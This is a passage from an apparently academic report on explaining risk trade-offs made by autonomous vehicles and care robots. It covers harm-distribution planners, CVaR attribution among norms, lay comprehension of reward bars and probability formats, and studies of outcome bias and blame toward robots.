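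| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists and raised the harm to its own passengers by 0.51. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car, but harm to people in other vehicles also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23 (the third column minus the fourth). That increase is about twice the increase for the car's own passengers.

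The Bayes principle caused slightly less total harm alone than when combined with the extra principles. Maximin alone caused almost as much total harm as ignoring risk altogether. It cut the harm to pedestrians and cyclists by about a third compared with the baseline, but the selfish planner cut it further. The smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, the totals of the combined and selfish planners differ by 0.33, which is less than one accident of the greatest possible harm, and the table gives no margins of error.

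The maximum acceptable risk made a larger difference. The combined planner's total harm fell from 15.21 without a limit to 12.00 with a limit of $10^{-5}$, then rose to 12.73 with a limit of $10^{-6}$. Geisslinger suggests that very cautious driving caused accidents because the simulated traffic could not react to a slow or stationary car.

### Accounting for a manoeuvre afterwards

One survey question shows what the planner could explain. In option A, one person has an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and a second person is safe. In option B, the first person has a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second has a 20% chance of a harm of 1, the maximum. If a car had to choose between two manoeuvres with these risks, its costs under the survey weights would be as follows. The contributions and totals are this report's calculations from Geisslinger's figures.

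| | Option A | Option B | Weight | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the first person | 0.48 | 0.28 | | |
| Risk to the second person | 0 | 0.20 | | |
| Bayes cost | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Equality cost | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.048 |
| Maximin cost | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Weighted total | 0.395 | 0.487 | | 0.092 |

The car would choose A. If the first person got hurt, we could use the planner's numbers to explain the choice fairly completely. A gave that person a high chance of moderate harm. The other manoeuvre would have made harm to them less likely and less severe, but would have exposed somebody else to a 20% chance of the worst possible harm. The car chose A because its weights favour avoiding the worst harm over sharing risk equally.

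An RDX over the principles would be accurate because their contributions add up to the total. Only the Bayes cost, however, splits into one share per person. The equality cost belongs to pairs of people, and the maximin cost depends only on whoever could suffer the greatest harm. An explanation therefore needs both the risk to each person and the contribution of each principle, and combining them in one chart would require an arbitrary rule for dividing the equality and maximin costs among people.

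A chart of these costs would not show the effect of the maximum acceptable risk. In another of Geisslinger's simulations, a car follows a slow scooter while trucks approach in the other lane. Without a limit, the car overtakes because the cost of driving slowly outweighs the risk. With a limit of $10^{-7}$, the planner rejects overtaking before comparing costs, and the car stays behind the scooter. If no path meets the limit, the planner ignores speed and minimises the risk cost alone. The explanation has to identify which case applied.

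### Why these weights, and how good are the estimates?

With equal weights, as in the 2022 simulations, options A and B tie at 0.44. The first person could reasonably ask why 247 strangers should break the tie. Most of them were men between 20 and 30, and Germans were heavily overrepresented. The weight on maximin varied between participants by about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger calls the averages a compromise and not a consensus, and suggests asking people in future which settings they could accept.

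For 80.6% of the survey's participants, some set of weights was consistent with all nine answers, which would happen only about 7% of the time if people answered at random. The three principles therefore describe how most participants chose, even though participants disagreed about how much each principle matters.

The survey left two other choices to the engineers. One is the power $\kappa$ to which the planner raises the greatest harm. Geisslinger set it by experiment to bring the maximin cost into a similar range to the others. The survey questions used the greatest harm directly, so the weight of 0.35 may not mean the same thing in the car as it did to the participants. The other choice is the weight of risk against speed, which he also set by experiment and which determines whether the car overtakes the scooter when there is no limit. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making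 in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* proposes judging vehicles by comparing their risks and benefits, as regulators do for medicines.

The principles are also disputed. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that some principles have been taken out of context and may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The table above shows such a conflict, since equality favours B and maximin favours A. Weighting the principles settles the conflict but doesn't show that either one should take priority.

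A single risk number per person doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The collision probability accounts for errors in predicting movement, but not errors in detecting other road users or locating the car. The normal distribution also spreads some probability over places where a vehicle can't drive, so Geisslinger expects it to underestimate collisions. The harm model doesn't account for how many people are in a vehicle or where they sit. With each of the single-principle planners, the car suffered the most harm even though its calculated risk was the lowest, so telling a passenger that the risk was low would have been misleading. The car suffered the most mainly because it could also hit fixed objects and the edge of the road.

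Tolksdorf and colleagues add that a car's own estimate of a risk leaves out how uncertain other road users are about the car. When a car overtakes in another driver's blind spot, its sensors may show enough room, while the other driver cannot tell what it will do. Their planner accounts for both views. In 683 simulated scenarios, a version that averaged them raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a version that considered only the car's view. They set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models for predicting it are still at an early stage. With both views available, an explanation to a cyclist that a pass was safe could state whose view it was based on.

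*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner that distributes risk differently. It ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order. Its explanations would need to include the ranking, as would those of a robot that ranks its norms.

### Judging a route by its worst cases

The Bayes principle uses averages, and maximin uses only the worst harm. CVaR, the average cost over a chosen worst share $\beta$ of outcomes, lies between them. The value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_x(C)$, is the cost that a trip stays at or below with probability $x$. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007), a paper on financial risk, gives the definition of CVaR, rewritten here for costs and a worst share.

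$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)=\frac{1}{\beta}\int_{1-\beta}^{1}\mathrm{VaR}_x(C)\,dx$$

For the care robot, we can average the penalties over the worst 5% of possible trips on each route. On the ward, these are the 2% of trips with an injury, which have a penalty of 100, and another 3% with no penalty. Through the private rooms, every trip has a penalty of 3 for the intrusion, which brings the penalty for the 0.1% with an injury to 103. Waiting always has a penalty of 6.

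$$\text{ward: }\frac{0.02\times100+0.03\times0}{0.05}=40,\qquad \text{rooms: }\frac{0.001\times103+0.049\times3}{0.05}=5,\qquad \text{waiting: }6$$

With the same probabilities and severities, a robot that minimises CVaR goes through the rooms, while one that uses the weighted sum goes across the ward. The result depends on the share, as the next table shows.

| Worst share of outcomes | Ward | Private rooms | Waiting | Choice |
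|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary average) | 2 | 3.1 | 6 | Cross the ward |
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 6 | Go through the rooms |
| 5% | 40 | 5 | 6 | Go through the rooms |
| 1% | 100 | 13 | 6 | Wait |

CVaR can also stay the same when risk rises sharply. If the chance of injury on the ward rose from 5% to 50%, the worst 5% of trips would still all be injuries, so the CVaR would stay at 100. A robot that used only CVaR would treat the two risks as equal.

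### Splitting the worst cases by norm

Unlike an ordinary average, the CVaR of a total is not always the sum of the CVaRs of its parts, because the worst outcomes for each norm may happen on different trips. For example, the shortcut has a 10% chance of injury and a 10% chance of late delivery. Calculated separately, the CVaR over the worst 5% of trips is 100 for injury and 6 for lateness, which adds up to 106. The CVaR of the total depends on whether the violations happen on the same trips.

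| Relation between the violations | CVaR of the total, worst 5% | Sum of the separate CVaRs |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 106 | 106 |
| Independent | 101.2 | 106 |
| Never together | 100 | 106 |

CVaR is sub-additive, which means the sum of the separate CVaRs is never lower than the CVaR of the total cost. The two are equal when the violations get worse together. They are also equal for the care robot's private rooms, but only because the intrusion is the same on every trip. An engineer who tested separate CVaRs on the care robot would see them add up to the total and might wrongly expect this in other cases.

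A correct split among the norms takes the trips with the highest total cost and averages each norm's cost over them. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) gives the formula for costs that vary continuously.

$$A_n=\mathbb{E}\big[C_n\mid C\ge \mathrm{VaR}_{1-\beta}(C)\big],\qquad \sum_n A_n=\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)$$

Here $C_n$ is the cost from norm $n$. The parts add up to the total because every norm's cost is averaged over the same trips. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) derives such contributions more generally from the fact that doubling every cost doubles the risk measure.

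Applied directly to the care robot, the formula fails. Ninety-eight percent of ward trips cost exactly 0, which is also the value at risk, so the condition includes every trip and the average comes out at 2. The remedy is to count only as many of the trips at the threshold as it takes to fill the 5%. *A tale of two allocations* (2026) includes them in proportion. If $\theta$ is the fraction of the threshold trips that count, the contribution is

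$$A_n=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[C_n\,\mathbf{1}_{C>\mathrm{VaR}}\big]+\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_n\,\mathbf{1}_{C=\mathrm{VaR}}\big]\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the ward, $\theta$ is $0.03/0.98$, or about 3%.

| Route | Injury | Privacy | Lateness | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Private rooms | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
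| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The rooms are 38 better than the ward on injury and 3 worse on privacy, so the MSX sets injury against privacy. With ordinary averages, the rooms' advantage on injury was only 1.9. Averaging over only the worst 5% of outcomes makes the injury bar 20 times longer, because all the injuries fall within that 5%.

These bars are easy to misread. Injury makes up 2 of the 5 points for the rooms, or 40%, but only one in fifty of the worst trips includes an injury. *A tale of two allocations* compares this kind of percentage with the average share that a component has of each bad outcome, which is about 2% for injury. Both figures are correct, but a patient who heard "40%" without explanation would probably picture far more injuries than there are.

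The chart can also leave out a norm. If no trip on the shortcut involves both an injury and a late delivery, the worst 5% of trips all involve injuries, so the bar for lateness is zero even though one delivery in ten is late. An explanation based on CVaR should therefore also give the overall probability of each violation.

### Whose attitude to risk?

An obvious objection is that caution about rare harm is a further value judgement, on top of the severities. With the care robot's severities, a thousand trips across the ward have an average total severity of 2,000, and a thousand through the rooms have 3,100. The robot accepts roughly 1,000 intrusions in exchange for 19 fewer injuries, although the intrusions have the higher total severity. A ward manager who trusts the severities could call this a mistake. Judging the robot by its worst 5% of trips could also count the same concern twice,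 if the staff set the severity of injury at 100 partly because rare accidents are so shocking.

The best reply is that the ordinary average also reflects an attitude to risk. It is CVaR with a share of 100%, and it treats one injury as exactly balanced by enough harmless trips. Every robot has to use some share, so leaving it at 100% is also a design choice. The objection does show that the robot must disclose its share, because people can't work it out from the route it chooses. A robot using an ordinary weighted sum with an injury severity of 2,000 would get the same totals of 40, 5 and 6, and would choose the same route for a different reason.

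Disclosure doesn't require everyone to agree on 5%. The rooms have the lowest CVaR for any share between about 3.3% and 63%, so an explanation can give that range:

> I went through the private rooms because I judge each route by the worst 5% of trips. Crossing the ward has a 2% chance of injuring someone, compared with 0.1% through the rooms, but going through the rooms is always an intrusion. If I had judged the routes by their average over all trips, I would have crossed the ward.

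A patient whose privacy the robot invaded can dispute the last sentence without knowing the term CVaR. She can say that the robot should take ordinary days into account as well as the worst ones. That complaint calls for a different correction than the complaint that the robot gives her privacy too little weight.

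## What lay people understood from reward bars and stated probabilities

A patient can dispute the care robot's reasons only if she understands them. The delivery-robot experiment is encouraging, but its participants saw expected minutes and collisions for whole routes. Reward bars are harder to read because they are measured in the agent's own points. Researchers have tested them on lay people mostly in games.

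### Reward bars in a tank game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a game in which an agent controls a tank. Each quarter of the map around the tank contains one object, which is a fort, town, city or another tank, and some of these are friendly. At every decision point the agent must attack one of them. It gains points for harming enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its friends, and any damage it takes carries over to the next map. The agent learned six component values, one for each type of reward, using drSARSA, the method introduced earlier.

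Anderson and colleagues assigned 124 people at Oregon State University to four groups. None of them majored in computer science or had ever taken an AI course. All four groups saw the map, the score and the agent's moves. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw reward bars for each possible attack, and a third also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the map that most affect the agent's values. The fourth saw both the reward bars and the saliency maps.

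At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its move and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers gave these descriptions up to 25 points for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, with small bonuses and deductions for details. The effect sizes in the next table are calculated from the paper's statistics and assume groups of equal size.

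| Comparison of descriptions | p-value | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and saliency maps, against neither | 0.005 | 0.74 |
| Everyone who saw bars, against everyone who did not | 0.012 | 0.46 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps, against everyone who did not | 0.086 | 0.31 |

The difference in the first row is about 23 points. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with none, so the evidence for bars alone is weaker than it appears from the second row.

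People did learn specific things from the bars. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen the bars. Only eight participants noticed a fault in the agent's values, and all eight had seen the bars. The fault was that the agent expected large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy, because drSARSA's values include the random attacks it made while exploring. The care robot's 5% chance of delay in the corridor example was the same kind of error.

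One of the eight thought the agent was afraid that a future map might contain only friendly forts. This explanation was wrong, and nothing in the chart could have corrected it, but it was a sensible reading because a bar does cover things that may happen later. A patient who saw an exaggerated injury bar might likewise invent a danger to explain it.

The results for predicting the agent's moves were mixed. At three decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. At another, everyone who saw only bars predicted wrongly. Bars helped people predict how the agent would treat enemy tanks, which it ignored unless there was no other enemy. Most people expected it to protect a friendly city from a tank, but those who had seen bars were more likely to predict that it would attack something else. None of the six reward types was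 for harming a tank, which probably explains the agent's behaviour. A missing bar can therefore be informative. For example, a nurse who saw no privacy bar on a robot's chart could learn that the robot had no reward for protecting privacy.

The bars also took effort to read. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that people who saw bars rated the task as more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps (effect size 0.54). The group that saw both explanations took more extra time than the sum of the extra times for bars alone and maps alone. It also accounted for 63% of the cases in which someone ran out of time.

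### Telling what an agent cares about

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people the narrower question of what an agent prioritizes. They recruited 164 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for each of two studies. After checks, they kept 127 in the study with a simulated highway and 159 in the one with *Pac-Man*.

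The study used several agents trained with different priorities. One car earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane, while another earned the most for keeping right. Participants compared pairs of these rewards and said which had higher priority for the agent, or that the two were equal.

Two of the four groups saw moments drawn at random from the agent's behaviour, and the other two saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects situations where the choice of action matters most. In each pair, one group watched short videos of the moments and the other saw still images with reward bars.

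Reward bars improved accuracy in both studies. In the highway study, both groups with bars did better than both groups without them (p-values between 0.014 and 0.018), and in *Pac-Man* the differences were clearer (p < 0.001). Showing important moments instead of typical ones helped only in *Pac-Man*, and only among people without bars. Averaged over all agents, people with bars did about as well with either kind of moment.

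Septon and colleagues report that important moments seemed to help when two priorities were close. The next table gives the share of correct answers in two such cases.

| What people saw | Car that preferred speed to changing lanes | *Pac-Man* agent that preferred ghosts to ordinary pills |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of typical moments | 18% | 12% |
| Videos of important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Typical moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
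| Important moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

The evidence for this is weak. The confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap in both columns. A random guess among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so no group did better than guessing on the *Pac-Man* question.

That failure matters for norms. In the paper, a ghost earned at least 20 points with a weight of 10, and an ordinary pill earned 1 point with a weight of 0.1. If the weights simply multiply the rewards, a ghost was worth at least 2,000 pills. The agent's values for ghosts and pills were still close, presumably because it could eat pills all the time and ghosts only occasionally. The care robot's bars also combine how much an event is worth with how often it happens. For its route through the private rooms, the privacy bar is 30 times longer than the injury bar, so someone asked which norm the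 robot gives more weight to would probably say privacy, although the robot's severity for an injury is 33 times higher than for a privacy violation.

Another reason for caution is that the groups with bars had an advantage in *Pac-Man*. The researchers decided the correct answers by watching the agents' values and actions, and the bars displayed those same values. The agents also learned their components with HRA, whose bars can be badly wrong about what will happen, and these studies asked only about the agents' preferences.

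People's own ratings were a poor guide to how well they understood. In the highway experiment, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In *Pac-Man*, people who saw videos of important moments but no reward bars were about as satisfied as those who saw bars, although they gave fewer correct answers.

### Later experiments, including disappointing ones

Reward bars don't show how each action might turn out, so Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) added simulated outcomes in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. Their method makes the simulated car take its second-best action, lets it drive on normally for a few steps, and shows the result next to what the car actually did. In two studies of simulated highway driving, people who saw both the bars and the simulated outcomes identified the agents' priorities better than people who saw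 only one of them.

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024) tested an explanation closer to a stated risk. Their agent steers towards a goal while avoiding obstacles, and the explanation gives one value for progress and another for risk. The risk value is a discounted probability of a safety violation, much like Geibel and Wysotzki's. The 270 participants saw either these two values at risky moments, a graph summarising the agent's typical situations and moves, or the graph with the values added. They then answered questions about what the agent would do at high risk, why it acted as it did, and whether it would reach the goal safely. The table gives the share of correct answers for agents that someone was deliberately disrupting.

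| Explanation | Agents without a safety mechanism | Agents with one |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and risk values | 48% | 69% |
| Graph | 60% | 74% |
| Graph with the values | 60% | 77% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that combining the graph with risk values is the most effective, but adding the values made no difference for the agents without a safety mechanism, where a warning matters most. The gain for the other agents was under four percentage points, and the paper's table gives no margins of error.

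Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents. For one safety mechanism, only 40% of the people who saw just the values picked correctly (which would be 12 of 30), fewer than the half expected from guessing. For the other two mechanisms, the figures were 93% and 77%. The risk values in the graphs were fairly inaccurate, with normalised errors between 33% and 63% compared with the agents' own estimates, and this may have contributed to the wrong choices.

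Even a correct understanding may not lead to a better decision. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), altered images of a game helped people recognise agents' strategies but did not help them choose the right agent for a task. A ward manager has to make that kind of choice, and would need to know both a robot's priorities and how well they fit the ward.

Specialists also have trouble with rewards. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people who work with reinforcement learning chose the reward function they thought would produce the better agent. When they saw only the reward functions, 55% did no better than random choice. Most did better when they also saw a score for how well each function matched a person's preferences. The study was small, with percentages consistent with only 11 participants.

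*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its explanations, which concern teams of simulated rescue robots, distinguish conditions that are certain from those that are uncertain. People predicted the robots' tasks better with these explanations than with a baseline, and the paper attributes the improvement to this distinction. The result suggests that lay readers can use information about uncertainty, though the explanations do not state how likely anything is.

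### Does anyone read a bar as an average?

The tank-game and highway studies leave this open. Anderson and colleagues described the bars to participants as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". Septon and colleagues told participants that the agent tries to predict its future total score. Both descriptions are fair, but neither mentions chance. A reader could take the ward's injury penalty of 2 to mean that the robot will do a small amount of harm on every trip.

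Researchers could easily test this by showing people the ward's injury bar and asking whether a trip could end with a penalty of 100, and how many trips out of a hundred would. Neither team asked such a question. Participants could name an agent's priorities correctly without knowing that the bars were averages.

These results also don't show that bars help people judge moral norms. Every agent on the highway lost 3 points for a crash, the only event that resembled harm to others, but the bars covered only speed, lane changes and keeping right. Participants in the tank game did see bars for harm to friends, but those friends were only pieces on a map, and nobody had to decide whether the agent had been right. Someone judging a hospital robot may understand the chart and still reject the idea of adding up injuries and intrusions.

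Saulières describes one application closer to a workplace, in which the bars compare two speeds for a robot sharing a task with a person. This setting is more relevant to the care robot because the person reading the bars is also the person the robot might hit.

### Percentages, counts and a hundred small pictures

If bars hide the chance of a violation, the robot can state it directly. It could say "2%" or use a natural frequency, which is a count of cases within one group, such as 20 out of 1,000 trips. Support for natural frequencies comes mainly from medicine, especially from questions about what a positive test result means.

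Similarly, suppose the care robot on the ward has a bump alarm that sounds on 90% of trips with an injury and on 5% of harmless trips. If 20 of every 1,000 trips involve an injury, the alarm sounds on 18 of those and on 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are from trips with an injury, though many people would guess that an injury is very likely when the alarm sounds. The 27% is easier to work out from the counts than from the percentages, which require a formula.

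The care robot's basic message, that crossing the ward injures someone on 2% of trips, requires no such calculation, so counts may help less there. None of the experiments described above compared "2%" with "20 in 1,000" for a robot's choice, so a designer who prefers either format is relying on an analogy with medicine.

Counts can also mislead, even when they are correct. If the risk is given as "2 in 100" for the ward and "1 in 1,000" for the private rooms, someone who notices only the first numbers will compare 2 with 1, although the real ratio is 20 to 1. Using the same total for both routes avoids this. It must also be clear which trips are being counted. If half of the trips are on busy mornings with a 3.5% chance of injury and half are at night with a 0.5% chance, the average is 2%, which is wrong for both mornings and nights.

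Here is the care robot's choice of the ward over the private rooms in three formats. The first is a chart of reward differences.

```
Privacy    ██████████████████████████████  3.0 better
Injury     ███████████████████  1.9 worse
Lateness   no difference
```

The chart contains everything that decided the choice under the weighted sum, and an engineer can check that the total is 1.1 in the ward's favour. Like any RDX, it leaves out how likely and severe an injury would be, along with the 0.1% risk that the two routes share.

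The second is a sentence with counts.

> I crossed the ward. On 1,000 trips like this one, I would expect to injure someone on 20. If I had gone through the private rooms instead, I would expect to injure someone on 1 trip in 1,000 and to intrude on people's privacy on all of them.

A patient can understand this sentence without knowing about points. It also makes clear that the robot accepts 19 more injuries to avoid 1,000 intrusions. But it leaves out the rule that made this acceptable. She could work out that the robot must treat an injury as less bad than about 53 intrusions, but few people would do that calculation, and she could not tell that the robot's actual figure is 33. The sentence also doesn't distinguish a bruise from a broken hip.

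The third is an icon array, a picture with one symbol for each trip.

```
Cross the ward            Go through the private rooms

X X . . . . . . . .       o o o o o o o o o o
. . . . . . . . . .       o o o o o o o o o o
. . . . . . . . . .       o o o o o o o o o o
. . . . . . . . . .       o o o o o o o o o o
. . . . . . . . . .       o o o o o o o o o o
. . . . . . . . . .       o o o o o o o o o o
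. . . . . . . . . .       o o o o o o o o o o
. . . . . . . . . .       o o o o o o o o o o
. . . . . . . . . .       o o o o o o o o o o
. . . . . . . . . .       o o o o o o o o o o

X = injury    o = intrusion    . = no violation
```

The picture shows at a glance that only a few trips across the ward cause harm. It could also show whether violations happen together, by putting two marks on the same trip. But it leaves out the risk of injury in the private rooms, because one trip in 1,000 doesn't fit into a picture of 100, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the rooms are perfectly safe. It also gives an injury and an intrusion the same space, which makes the rooms look far worse than the ward to anyone who doesn't think about what the symbols mean.

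### Showing examples of what may happen

Simulated trips are a fourth format. They are more concrete than any count, and the work of Amitai and colleagues suggests that they add to what people understand from reward bars. But they can miss rare events. Even a set of 100 simulated trips would contain no injury about 13% of the time for the ward and about 90% of the time for the private rooms.

The designer could instead choose the most important clips, as HIGHLIGHTS does. The injury would then appear, but a patient who saw someone fall in one of five clips might think it happens on one trip in five. Random clips have the opposite problem because they usually leave the injury out, so either kind needs to be shown with a count of how often it happens.

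Adding more formats can overwhelm people, as participants in the tank game found. Anderson and colleagues recommend giving explanations on demand, so that people can ask for more detail if they need it. For the care robot, that could mean giving everyone the sentence with counts and showing the bars only to those who ask how the robot weighed the two harms.

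## How people judge a robot that took a risk and caused harm

The number of injuries per thousand trips describes a choice before the robot makes it, but people usually ask for an explanation afterwards, when they know how the trip ended. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgment of a decision.

In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. Across all pairs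 of cases that differed only in the result, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether a decision's result should affect its rating. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven also showed the bias toward successful decisions. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

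In another experiment, 111 students imagined a partner who drew cards for them both, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The partner always switched decks after the first draw, and in some versions started with the unknown deck. In those versions, switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, so the partner who lost had decided better than the partner who won. The students nevertheless favored the partner who won. After two wins, 13 of 29 became more willing to let the partner decide for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

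Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found the effect again.

The students who rated the heart operation were shown the 8% figure, so a nurse who knows that the care robot estimated a 2% chance of injury may still think worse of its decision because somebody fell. One participant, who thought that results should count, wrote that survivors "would not be satisfied by an explanation based on statistics alone".

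### Blame for the robot and for the people who run it

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The season was either rainy, so that the fertiliser washed out and nobody fell ill, or dry, so that many people suffered serious health problems. Participants rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how far Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it. Stuart and Kneer treat the last two ratings as signs of a guilty mind, such as recklessness.

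The table gives partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in ratings due to one factor, leaving out the variation due to the others.

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame | Attributed knowledge | Attributed desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 0.189 | 0.219 | 0.574 | 0.132 |
| Whether people fell ill | 0.018 | 0.002 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Employee, company or robot | 0.001 (not significant) | 0.038 | not significant | not significant |

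What Jarvis knew mattered far more to people's judgments than what happened. People attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee, and they did not switch to weaker wording, such as that the robot "had information", when Stuart and Kneer offered it.

Oddly, when the robot knew about the pollution, people blamed it less if the harm happened than if it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm people look for a human to hold responsible, and so hold back from blaming the machine. They also warn that a robot that learns from spoken feedback could come to prefer the riskier option if it gets less blame after doing more harm. But this finding is shaky because the p-value was 0.047, the four groups who read about the robot had only about 45 people each, and the paper tests many comparisons.

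The story gave no probability, so participants had to guess how reckless it was to use the fertiliser. In a separate experiment, reported in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, the same two researchers, Kneer and Stuart, told 347 people that a robot was aware of a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater and used the fertiliser anyway. Whether anyone fell ill made no significant difference to how reckless, wrong or blameworthy people thought the robot was. It did make a small, significant difference to how wrong they thought the company was to put the robot in charge (p = 0.029), and the difference in how much they blamed the company fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). People may therefore judge a hospital by the outcome of its robot's decision even when they don't judge the robot that way. People also blamed the robot less if it had no concept of human health, but thought worse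 of the company for relying on it.

*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), a book by César Hidalgo and colleagues, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 randomised experiments as evidence. Participants judged either only humans or only machines, and they considered a self-driving car's part in an accident more harmful and immoral than the same action by a human driver. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains the pattern with a simple model in which moral ratings of a machine depend almost entirely on the harm, while ratings of a person depend on the harm multiplied by the perceived intention. An accident has little or no intention behind it, so it counts for less against a person. But an article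 for the World Economic Forum (2021) reports that in scenarios about biased hiring and university admissions, people rated human bias as slightly more harmful than machine bias.

This is hard to reconcile with the fertiliser experiments. Part of the explanation may be that the studies asked different questions. Someone can think a machine did something terrible and still blame whoever installed it. The scenarios also differ, since the company's robot knew about the pollution, while the self-driving car had an accident.

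A good outcome can also bring a machine credit. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver with an AI warning system, in stories that ended with or without a crash. Participants rated the responsibility of each on a 200-point scale. When the system was active, they rated it 86 points more responsible when a crash was avoided than when one happened, while the driver's rating hardly changed. In a follow-up with 194 people, participants gave a system without AI no share of the responsibility for a crash. Longin and colleagues call the 86-point gap an outcome bias, but participants may have reasoned that a warning contributes to avoiding a crash and does not contribute to a crash when the driver fails to use it. That reasoning does not apply to the care robot, because it picked the route itself.

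### Whether reasons reduce blame

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) reports the study that comes closest to the care robot's situation. Forty-four students each went on two simulated military missions behind a guide, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, whose job was to keep them away from explosives. In each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead and hurt nobody. Afterwards, the guide said in one mission that its sensor had been too weak, and in the other that it had knowingly exposed the student to danger by choosing the quickest route because they were losing time.

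The students rated the guide three times on a scale from 1 to 5. Benevolence means concern for the student's welfare, and integrity means holding to acceptable principles.

| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
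| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Admitting an error improved all three ratings. Explaining the choice improved only the ability rating, and the benevolence rating fell further. Whether the guide was a human or a robot made no difference.

This is a problem for reward decomposition, because every RDX explains a choice. Ratings of the guide's ability went up after the error explanation, even though a weak sensor will still be weak on the next mission and should make people doubt that ability. A company could therefore keep its customers' trust by describing a deliberate trade-off as a fault. The evidence is limited, because the study was small and nobody got hurt. Every student also heard an explanation, so some of the recovery may only reflect students calming down after the explosion. Neither explanation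 mentioned how likely an explosion had been.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants, in which a robot could reduce moral disapproval by naming the norms and values that its action upheld. This worked better than only explaining why it acted, and it worked even on people who disagreed with the action. Those people still blamed the robot for breaking a norm, but they trusted its general competence to make decisions.

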